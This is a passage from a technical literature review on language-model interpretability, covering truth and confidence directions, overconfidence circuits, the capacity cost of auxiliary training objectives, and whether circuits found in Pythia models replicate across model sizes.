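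Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such directions in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, and examined the activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. Swapping activations around this position between a true and a false statement changed the model's preference for "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the model uses what it stores there.

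The models represented comparisons of numbers differently. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, one direction separated true from false for both kinds of comparison. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent truth in a more general way.

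The opposite directions suggest that a probe can learn something other than truth. Paris and France are closely associated, both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France". The probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to statements about cities correlated with their truth at 0.85, but at −0.63 when the statements were negated. A probe trained only on statements without negation could therefore do well by detecting likely text.

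#### Consistency across models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
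| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Larger models do better within each generation, but Llama-3.1-8B matches a model with 13 billion parameters and clearly beats another of nearly the same size as itself. Bao and colleagues therefore relate consistency to a model's general capability. Their threshold is low, since an AUROC just above 0.5 has little practical use.

As a control, probes were also tested on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. They had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes on the trained model were therefore detecting something it had learned in training.

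#### Where the directions fail

Bao and colleagues probed a single layer in each model, but the result can depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. It worked on both kinds only from the middle layers onwards. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

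The failure in Llama-2-7B could therefore mean that the model has no general truth direction, or that the direction appears in a different layer from the one Bao and colleagues chose. Comparisons across sizes should probe every layer. If the general direction takes many layers to form, a six-layer model might never form it, though these experiments don't test that.

Poulis and colleagues found two other limits:

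- Probes failed on statements that require several steps to check. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 when the model had to count cities in a list of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.
- Adding the question "Is the following correct?" changed the directions. For simple facts, they became almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question.

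The smallest model tested was Gemma 2 2B. A model with a few million parameters stores few facts about cities, so a probe that fails on statements about cities might show only that the model lacks those facts. Statements about a story in its prompt would be a fairer test.

### A stored confidence estimate

When a model states its confidence, it could work out the number at that moment or retrieve an estimate it formed earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompt showed the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels. The model can't attend to later text, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

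Nevertheless, when the researchers moved these activations along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases, the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Changing the very next token had no effect. At the final token before the reply, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the model retrieves the estimate later.

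Another experiment replaced the line-break activations for a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

Blocking the final token's attention to the question or answer changed about 10% of the confidence levels, no more than in a control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, but only with a short prompt. With the full prompt, the information probably travels through other tokens as well.

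The evidence for a stored estimate is good, but the line break isn't its only location. After the answer was scrambled, restoring the original activations at the line break in one layer recovered only 24% of the lost confidence. The model was also told in its prompt that it would see its own earlier answer, which may have triggered some evaluation, so it is less certain that models form the estimate whenever they answer a question.

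Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. This helps explain why stated confidence and other signals often disagree. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), although Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored estimate as a richer evaluation of the answer.

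The pattern appeared in models as small as Qwen2.5 7B, where steering had a weaker effect than in Gemma. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons at length, replacing the activations at the line break with an average had no effect. Its written reasoning also contained information about confidence, which the model could presumably use instead of those activations.

### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

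In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their measure was the average logit of six high confidence numbers (from 70 to 99) minus the average logit of six low ones (from 0 to 30).

They started with questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced each wrong answer with the correct one. In some cases this *lowered* the model's confidence, and they used these cases to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. In Qwen2.5-3B, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections from either model eliminated 74–79% of its preference for high numbers.

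In Qwen2.5-3B, the most important components were mainly feed-forward blocks in the last third of the network. Zhao and colleagues then shifted the outputs of the top ten components away from overconfidence while each model stated its confidence. The table shows the ECE before and after steering, on questions about obscure facts (PopQA), questions from Google searches (NQOpen) and MMLU.

| Model | PopQA | NQOpen | MMLU |
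|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.281 → 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.507 → 0.088 | 0.171 → 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | 0.626 → 0.109 | – |

These are the best results from a range of steering strengths, chosen on the same questions, so they are somewhat optimistic. Platt scaling, which fits a simple correction curve to the stated scores, gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons Zhao and colleagues made on the 3-billion-parameter models. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that these components affect confidence.

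Steering can also remove useful information from confidence scores. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the uncertainty part of the Brier score couldn't have changed, and the confidence scores had almost certainly become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

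#### What the circuit responds to

A further control shows that the circuit doesn't detect errors. The researchers replaced wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B, such as "architect" for a politician's occupation, with the right answer, a rewording of it, a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). All four replacements reduced the preference for high numbers by similar amounts, by 7.7 to 8.7 logits. The circuit evidently favours the model's own answer, whether or not it is right.

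A model could form a moderately informative estimate of its answer after giving it, then add a general bias towards high numbers when it states its confidence. Stored evaluations and inflated confidence could therefore coexist, although they seem to conflict. Separate experiments found a stored estimate and an inflating circuit in Qwen2.5 7B, so that model would be a good place to test how they interact.

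The circuit occupies a similar part of the network at both Qwen sizes. Nine of the top ten components in the 7-billion-parameter model are feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 27 of 28. Before steering, the larger model was more overconfident on both sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues' smallest models had about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers' method requires a model that can follow an instruction to state its confidence.

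### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A model could also use its confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction intended to represent confidence. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

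The change is large, but its interpretation is less clear. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the two were closer. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for the abstain option itself. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from probability moving from that option to the real answers. Since the model chooses the most probable option, this shift is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain.

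Accuracy also changed less than one would expect if the model had been declining the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when steering made it answer only 33.5% of the questions, and 53.7% right when it answered 93%.

GPT-4o, tested without steering, showed a similar weakness. Its decisions to abstain were related to its confidence, but only loosely. Its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 and predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. When GPT-4o could abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer them all. If it had answered only the 43.4% with the highest confidence, its accuracy would have been roughly 94%, assuming that confidence on right and wrong answers follows normal curves of equal width.

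Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models they analysed, after accounting for answer probabilities. Gemma 3 27B was the smallest of the four and the only one they steered, so the study provides no evidence about small models. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

A small base model can't follow an instruction to abstain, but researchers could run a similar test on one trained with an "I don't know" token. They could steer the model along a confidence direction and measure how the token's probability changes. Pythia-410M would be a reasonable starting point, since it is the smallest Pythia model that Cohen and colleagues trained stably with the token.

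## Whether small models suffer more when objectives compete

A network that learns to signal its uncertainty must use weights and activations that it also uses to predict text. Small models have fewer of both, so one would expect a second objective to harm their performance more. Geometric arguments and experiments with other pairs of objectives give this some support, but the harm also depends on the second objective and how researchers train for it.

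### Overlap in narrow layers

A network represents many features, which are properties of its input such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in the network's activations. A layer of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of every overlapping feature active at the same time, which is a form of interference.

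For random directions, the typical overlap depends only on the width. Take two random vectors of length 1, and rotate the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their overlap is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m. The typical overlap is therefore

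$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}},$$

or about 0.088 at width 128 (Pythia-14M) and 0.016 at width 4,096 (Pythia-6.9B).

Suppose ten other features are active, each as strongly as the one we want to read. Their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total interference is typically √(10/m) of the signal, or 28% at width 128 and 5% at width 4,096.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) connects this overlap to a model's loss. The paper uses a toy network that compresses a long list of features, some active much more often than others, into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. When the network represented only the most common features, its loss depended on how often the others occurred. When it represented all of them, most of the loss came from overlap. An active feature adds an error to the reconstruction of every feature it overlaps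 with, and the loss squares that error, so the loss fell in proportion to 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies.

They then examined the output tables of four families of released models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The loss L fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{0.91}} + L_0,$$

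where C is a constant and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The exponent is close to the toy network's value of 1.

The match is good evidence that the output layers of real models are crowded, but weaker evidence that the crowding causes the loss, because the wider models in these families also tend to be deeper. Liu and colleagues expect the processing in the layers to contribute a similar share of the loss, and a fit against width can't separate that contribution from the effect of crowding.

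Very small models may be even more crowded than the formula suggests. In a model of width m, at most m(m+1)/2 directions can all have the same, smallest possible overlap with one another. In the toy network, features beyond roughly that number had larger overlaps. The limit is 8,256 for Pythia-14M (width 128) and 32,896 for Pythia-31M (width 256), both below Pythia's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. It is 131,328 for Pythia-70M (width 512), so the two smaller models may have larger overlaps that Pythia-70M avoids. A tiny model with a vocabulary of a few thousand tokens would avoid them too.

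#### The cost of one more direction

To estimate how much a confidence signal would add to the crowding, suppose that the network reserves one whole dimension for it and that the width-dependent part of the loss is C/m, where m is the width. That part then rises to C/(m − 1), an increase of 0.8% at width 128 and 0.02% at width 4,096. Because this part of the loss was already 32 times as large in the narrow model, its absolute increase there is about 1,000 times as large.

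By this argument, small models do suffer more, but a penalty of 0.8% of one part of the loss would be hard to detect. A large penalty would have to come from computing the confidence signal, since storing it takes so little space.

### Single-purpose neurons

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain neurons that respond to several unrelated features. If most neurons turned out to respond to only one feature, the case for superposition might seem weaker.

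But mixed neurons and overlapping directions are different things, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the features' directions rather than by the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder, meaning a rule for reading features from the activations, must recover each feature to a set accuracy. Two features at right angles don't interfere, but if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features. Conversely, neurons that each respond to only one feature can write to overlapping directions. Pythia-14M has 3,072 feed-forward neurons that all add vectors to a residual stream of width 128, so at most 128 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another. The overlap arithmetic would therefore still apply to the residual stream, where a confidence head usually reads,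 even if every neuron responded to only one feature.

Overlap doesn't always cause errors, though. Two features can share a single dimension if one uses positive values and the other negative ones. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, can then recover each feature separately, and they interfere only when both are active. Recovery becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout of the same dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained. A linear confidence head is therefore more exposed to interference than the network's own nonlinear layers.

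### Shared directions and conflicting gradients

Two objectives compete if the weight changes that help one harm the other. They can use the same direction without competing. For example, a direction that tracks how predictable a passage is could help with both next-token prediction and confidence.

Let $g_{\text{LM}}$ and $g_{\text{conf}}$ be the gradients of the language-modelling loss and the confidence loss, λ the weight on the confidence loss and η the size of a training step. One small step on the combined loss changes the language-modelling loss by about

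$$-\eta\,\bigl(\lVert g_{\text{LM}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_{\text{LM}}\cdot g_{\text{conf}}\bigr).$$

If the gradients point in similar directions, the confidence loss speeds up language learning. If they oppose each other, it slows language learning or even reverses it. If they are at right angles, it has no effect on language learning at that step.

This describes one training step, and the gradients change over time. Two objectives may be compatible early on and compete later, once the network has made all the changes that help both. Measurements of gradient conflict can also miss damage. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that performance on some objectives got worse during joint training even when the gradients did not strongly conflict. The safest test is to compare the final losses with and without the second objective.

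### Predicting several tokens at once

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, using models trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once. A shared trunk of layers processes the text, and a separate one-layer head predicts each future token.

"Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction" trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict several upcoming tokens of code at once. The smaller models solved fewer programming problems than ordinary next-token models of the same size, while the larger ones solved more. At 13 billion parameters, the model solved 12% more problems in one set and 17% more in another.

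A capacity limit would produce this pattern, but so could the experiment's design. To keep the total parameter count equal, the researchers removed one layer from the trunk for every extra head, so a model that predicts four tokens has three fewer layers for next-token prediction. Losing three layers would halve the depth of Pythia-14M but reduce Pythia-12B's by only a twelfth.

Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, trained some models with linear heads, which leave the trunk intact. The table gives these models' next-token loss in bits per byte of new text, so lower is better. The last two rows are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

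| Training | Word pieces, 1.3B | Word pieces, 3B | Bytes, 1.3B | Bytes, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Four tokens throughout | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| One token, rising to four | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Four tokens, falling to one | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

When tokens were word pieces, as is usual, predicting four throughout training raised the loss by about 10% at 1.3 billion parameters and 9% at 3 billion. Heads that took layers from the trunk gave almost the same losses (1.18 and 1.11), so missing layers can't be the main cause of the increase.

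The penalty is slightly smaller in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. These models also probably did not run out of capacity, because they trained on only about 1.7 billion tokens, little more than one per parameter at the smaller size. Pythia-14M trained on more than 20,000 tokens per parameter.

The last row is also evidence against a fixed capacity limit. There, the models started by predicting the next four tokens and predicted one fewer after each quarter of training, ending with only the next token. This removed about two thirds of the penalty for word pieces. For bytes, which are easier to predict several at a time, it gave a lower loss than ordinary training at both sizes. Much of the penalty therefore depended on the training schedule and on how hard the extra targets were.

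*KORMo* (2025) reports a similar penalty in a model of 1.33 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. With multi-token prediction, the model's average over nine test scores fell from 43.4 to 41.4. Individual results ranged from a drop of 16 points on easy science questions to a gain of 9 points on one version of TruthfulQA. That gain may not mean much, because a model that learns less from its training text may also pick up fewer misconceptions.

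#### An extra objective that helped the smallest models

In another experiment, Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 1 billion non-embedding parameters on children's stories. They replaced the characters' names in the test stories with random two-token names. Once such a name has appeared, a model can predict its second token by copying it from earlier in the text.

Models of up to 30 million parameters learned to do this much better when trained to predict two tokens at once, but the advantage disappeared at 100 million. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that the extra target teaches a model to carry information from one position in the text to another, which larger models learn without it. When they trained on a richer mixture, mostly books, the advantage remained only at the two smallest sizes.

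The test covers one skill, and the researchers used its results to choose when to stop training. Even so, it is the multi-token experiment whose model is closest in size to a few million parameters, and its result contradicts the idea that small models always do worse with a second objective.

### Translation into several languages

A clearer effect of size comes from translation. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared models that learned a single language pair with models of the same size that learned several. They measured interference as

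$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{together}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}.$$

If the loss on English–Spanish is 2.0 when a model learns only that pair and 2.1 when it also learns others, I is −0.05. A positive value means the other languages helped.

The four models had 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters, excluding embeddings. All had twelve layers, with widths from 256 to 2,048. When English–Spanish made up a fifth of the training data, interference was severe in the two smallest models and absent in the 176-million-parameter model. The largest model clearly benefited from the other languages.

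Because depth stayed fixed, this is better evidence about width than most comparisons of released models. The amount of data also mattered. The 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish sentence pairs behaved much like the 44-million-parameter model with 3.8 million pairs. A small model may therefore have room for a second objective if its main task is also small, as when it is trained on simple stories.

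Every model also trained for at most 100,000 steps, so a model with Spanish as a fifth of its data trained on about a fifth as much Spanish as the Spanish-only model. Adding a confidence objective need not reduce the language data in this way, because a confidence head can learn from the same tokens as the language model.

The balance between languages also mattered. Developers often train more on rare languages by raising each language's share of the data to the power 1/T and rescaling. If two languages make up 90% and 10% of the data, the common setting of T = 5 raises the rarer one's share of training to 39%. In the two larger models, T = 1 or 2 often worked better for both common and rare languages. In the two smaller models, gains on rare languages mostly came with worse results on common ones. Similarly, a loss weight that works in a large model may work poorly in a small one.

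### Preference training

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covered an even wider range, with seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. People chose between two replies at a time, and a preference model learned to predict their choices. The language models then learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

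When prompts contained no solved examples, this training lowered the small models' average accuracy on seven standard tests but raised it for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With solved examples, those two largest models did about as well as before. Bai and colleagues call the loss in small models a severe "alignment tax" and warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

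The smallest model is nominally about the size of Pythia-14M, so the result looks relevant to tiny models, though limited capacity isn't the only possible cause. Nearly all the replies that people compared came from 52-billion-parameter models. The preference model probably judged replies from much smaller models less reliably because they look different, and the small models' training was in fact less stable.

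The training also had no language-modelling loss and only a very small penalty for moving away from the original model, so small models may have lost skills because little protected those skills. OpenAI avoided this kind of loss in InstructGPT by mixing ordinary text prediction into the preference training. A confidence objective trained together with the language-modelling loss would have the same protection.

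The preference models are a closer parallel, because they learned to recognise both helpful and harmless replies, two objectives that often conflict. Larger preference models did better at both and were much less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Preference models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident.

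### When size is not the deciding factor

In other experiments, the model family or the choice of objectives mattered more than size. Lu and Jiang used reinforcement learning to make models solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. They tried nine standard methods for combining the three goals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the methods made the answers more concise and clearer but less accurate, and the model learned nothing with the ninth. In Qwen3-1.7B, which is almost the same size, seven of the nine improved accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

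Larger models showed the same divide. Accuracy fell in every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B. A roughly fivefold increase in size therefore mattered less than the change from one Qwen generation to the next.

Lu and Jiang explain the falls in accuracy with a simple rule. Training on a combined score improves a goal if the replies with higher combined scores also tend to do better on that goal. With two goals, accuracy a and conciseness b, and weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$, accuracy improves at first if

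$$\lambda_a \operatorname{Var}(a) + \lambda_b \operatorname{Cov}(a, b) > 0.$$

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.06 with conciseness, because short answers are more often wrong. With equal weights of 1, the two terms sum to −0.02, so accuracy falls. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises its variance term to 0.08 and the sum to +0.02, so accuracy rises.

Model size isn't part of the rule, but it could still matter by affecting a model's initial ability. According to their analysis, training can stall if the model rarely produces the best reply, and small models presumably produce it less often. The rule also applies to reinforcement learning, so it would be directly relevant to a confidence reward like the one Park and colleagues used, but less relevant to an ordinary supervised head.

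#### Mixed results in a very small transformer

Extra objectives can help a small network with some tasks and hurt it on others. Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoPRISM*, started with a three-layer transformer that reads a day of blood glucose measurements and has a width of 128, the same as Pythia-14M. They added objectives that push information about the person, the day and the sensor into separate parts of the model's final output, then discarded the sensor part.

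The new objectives gave an average AUROC of 0.680 across fourteen combinations of task and dataset, compared with 0.659 for the original method. But the original did better on tasks about the next hour or day and on the response to meals. Its predictions of how one person's glucose would respond to different meals correlated with the actual responses at 0.355, compared with 0.212 for the new version. Keeping the sensor part improved performance on these short-term tasks, so discarding it explains some of the loss.

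Short-term forecasting is the nearest equivalent here to next-token prediction, so this result suggests that an average score can hide damage to the main task. The comparison uses only one network size, so it can't show whether the damage would have been smaller in a wider network.

#### Auxiliary losses that made no difference

Some extra losses have no measurable effect on calibration. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) built an image classifier with four auxiliary losses meant to improve its internal representations, for example by keeping different classes apart. They then removed the losses one at a time. The full version had an ECE of 0.0244. With one loss removed, the ECE was between 0.0225 and 0.0238, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

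Removing a layer from the encoder had a larger effect, raising the ECE to 0.0324 and the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.223. Three runs per version are too few to rule out a small effect of the losses, and the difference in ECE for the shallower encoder is borderline. The classifier also used features from a separate pretrained network, and none of the four losses trained a confidence score directly.

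One of Stekel's text encoders got a slightly better Brier score when trained without its Brier penalty. A loss aimed at calibration may therefore not improve it, which is a reason to measure the benefits of a confidence objective as carefully as its drawbacks.

### Two objectives at 4 and 80 million parameters

In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) trained image networks with 4 million or 80 million parameters on two objectives with equally weighted losses. One branch of each network classified handwritten digits, and the other identified which training image the network had been given. The study also varied the number of layers the branches shared, from one to four.

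Sharing more layers improved the larger network but could hurt the smaller one. Kayyam and colleagues suggest that the two tasks competed for limited capacity in the smaller network. The pattern fits that explanation, though they didn't test it separately.

Their second task requires far more memorisation than a confidence objective would. The training set has 60,000 images in ten classes, and the second branch had to distinguish each image from the roughly 6,000 in its class. That takes about 12.6 bits per image, or roughly 750,000 bits for the whole set. A confidence head has to learn a general rule for when the network is likely to be wrong and doesn't need to memorise individual examples.

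### What to expect from a confidence objective

A confidence objective is also a much smaller addition to training than multi-token prediction. Predicting four tokens adds three cross-entropy losses, each weighted the same as the original but for a harder prediction. A confidence head makes one yes-or-no prediction per token. If a model's top prediction is right for 30% of tokens, a head that always outputs 30% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61 nats. The loss can't go below zero, so no head could reduce it by more than that, however much capacity it used.

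We can also limit the cost more tightly. A jointly trained network could always keep the weights it would have learned from text alone and use the head that works best on them. If training finds the lowest combined loss, it must do at least as well as that. Therefore

$$L_{\text{LM}}^{\text{joint}} - L_{\text{LM}}^{\text{alone}} \;\le\; \lambda\,\bigl(L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{frozen}} - L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{joint}}\bigr).$$

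The left side is the increase in language-modelling loss. The right side is λ times the reduction in confidence loss compared with a head on a frozen model. If λ is 0.1 and joint training lowers the confidence loss from 0.55 to 0.50, the language-modelling loss should rise by at most 0.005.

This limit holds at every size, but training may not reach the lowest combined loss. Degradation well above the limit would therefore suggest a problem with the training procedure rather than a lack of capacity, as in the collapse of the two smallest Pythia models during "I don't know" training.

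Within the limit, a confidence objective could still harm a small model's text predictions more than a large model's. The translation results and the 4-million-parameter image network make that plausible, but the overlap arithmetic suggests that the difference will be small if the confidence head needs only one direction. With a modest λ, a model of a few million parameters can probably learn the objective without predicting text much worse. This is a guess by analogy, because none of these experiments trained a confidence head on a language model of that size.

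The missing experiment is to train the same head with the same λ, both jointly with the language model and on a frozen copy, at several widths. Pythia-14M, 31M and 70M would be a good start, because all three have six layers but differ in width (128, 256 and 512). A third copy of each model, trained further on text alone for as long as the joint version, would provide the baseline for the language-modelling loss.

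If joint training degrades narrower models more, without a larger improvement over the frozen head, then competing objectives hurt small models more. If the jointly trained head is no better than the frozen one at any width, there is no reason to accept even slight degradation.

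## Replications of internal findings across model sizes

No published study appears to have ablated a confidence mechanism in a language model of a few million parameters. But researchers have tested other internal findings at several model sizes, and their results suggest what usually carries over. Most of these findings concern attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, or circuits, which are groups of heads and feed-forward blocks that perform a task together.

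Whether a finding carries over depends partly on what counts as the same finding. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- Function: they do the same job.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
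- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way.
- Configuration: their weights or activations have the same geometry.

Entropy neurons, for example, have a similar function in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B. The search for the wind-tunnel curve in Pythia-410M tested for a match in configuration and found only a weak one.

### Attention to the previous token

Trott tested development and position on a very simple behaviour, attention to the token immediately before. The score for head h is

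$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that token i gives to the token before it. A head that always looks one token back scores 1.

The test used nine training runs each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, making it one of the few studies to include the smallest sizes. At all four sizes, the highest score in the model began to climb after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. The trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

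Those correlations make the agreement look closer than it is. Every trajectory starts low, rises once and levels off, so any two that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Twelve of the sixteen checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, which helps date the onset but gives little information about later training.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the run, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. The trajectories varied modestly with size. In larger models, they started earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. On this evidence, a tiny model is likely to have a previous-token head, but a weaker one than a larger model has, and a researcher should search every layer for it.

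#### Similar attention, different function

Trott measured where attention heads attend, but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found that this difference matters at 14 million parameters. They studied ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", where "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. They found two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, and more such heads in Pythia-410M.

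They then changed the sentences in two ways. With a phrase such as "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in Pythia-14M attended mainly to "of", so it had apparently been attending to the previous token in the original sentences too. When the clue was a verb, largely different heads responded. Several heads in Pythia-410M kept attending to the clue after both changes. The original sentences alone would have suggested that the two models had the same kind of head.

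Ablating the target heads also had about 30 times as much effect in Pythia-14M as in Pythia-410M. It reduced the model's fit to human judgements of meaning (R²) more than ablating other heads in the same layers did, by an extra 0.03 in Pythia-14M and 0.001 in Pythia-410M. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so each head is a much smaller part of the larger model, and other heads may perform the same function. A weak ablation result in a large model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a mechanism found in a small one.

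*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a related difference in induction heads, which complete repeated patterns by predicting B after "A B … A". In experiments that traced these heads to particular training examples, the heads of Pythia-14M mostly changed in the same direction, while in Pythia-160M some grew stronger as others weakened. Such compensation could also hide the effect of an ablation.

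### Circuits across the Pythia family

Replicating a circuit is a stricter test than replicating a single head because the circuit's steps have to work together. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

They examined one task in most detail. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to", a model should predict "Anna". The circuit has three steps:

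1. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence.
3. A last group copies the name that occurred once and lowers the probability of the repeated one.

For each step, the researchers ablated the expected heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed.

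The heads in the circuit changed during training. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task. The circuit also differed slightly between sizes, with Pythia-160M lacking one type of repetition-detecting head that the larger models used. Pythia-70M never learned the task, so there was no circuit to compare.

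Pythia models of different sizes formed the same types of attention heads at similar points in training. Most formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-copying heads between 2 and 8 billion. But the models were trained on the same data, which may explain much of this agreement. Tigges and colleagues note that they studied only one model family and only tasks easy enough for small models.

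#### Do larger models have larger circuits?

Tigges and colleagues also report that the number of components in a circuit rises with model size, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the task. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the four correlations does.

Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size here. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for a copying circuit. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. Their method removes connections between components one at a time and keeps those whose removal would noticeably change the output. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

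| Model | Attention heads | Possible connections | Share kept | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 |
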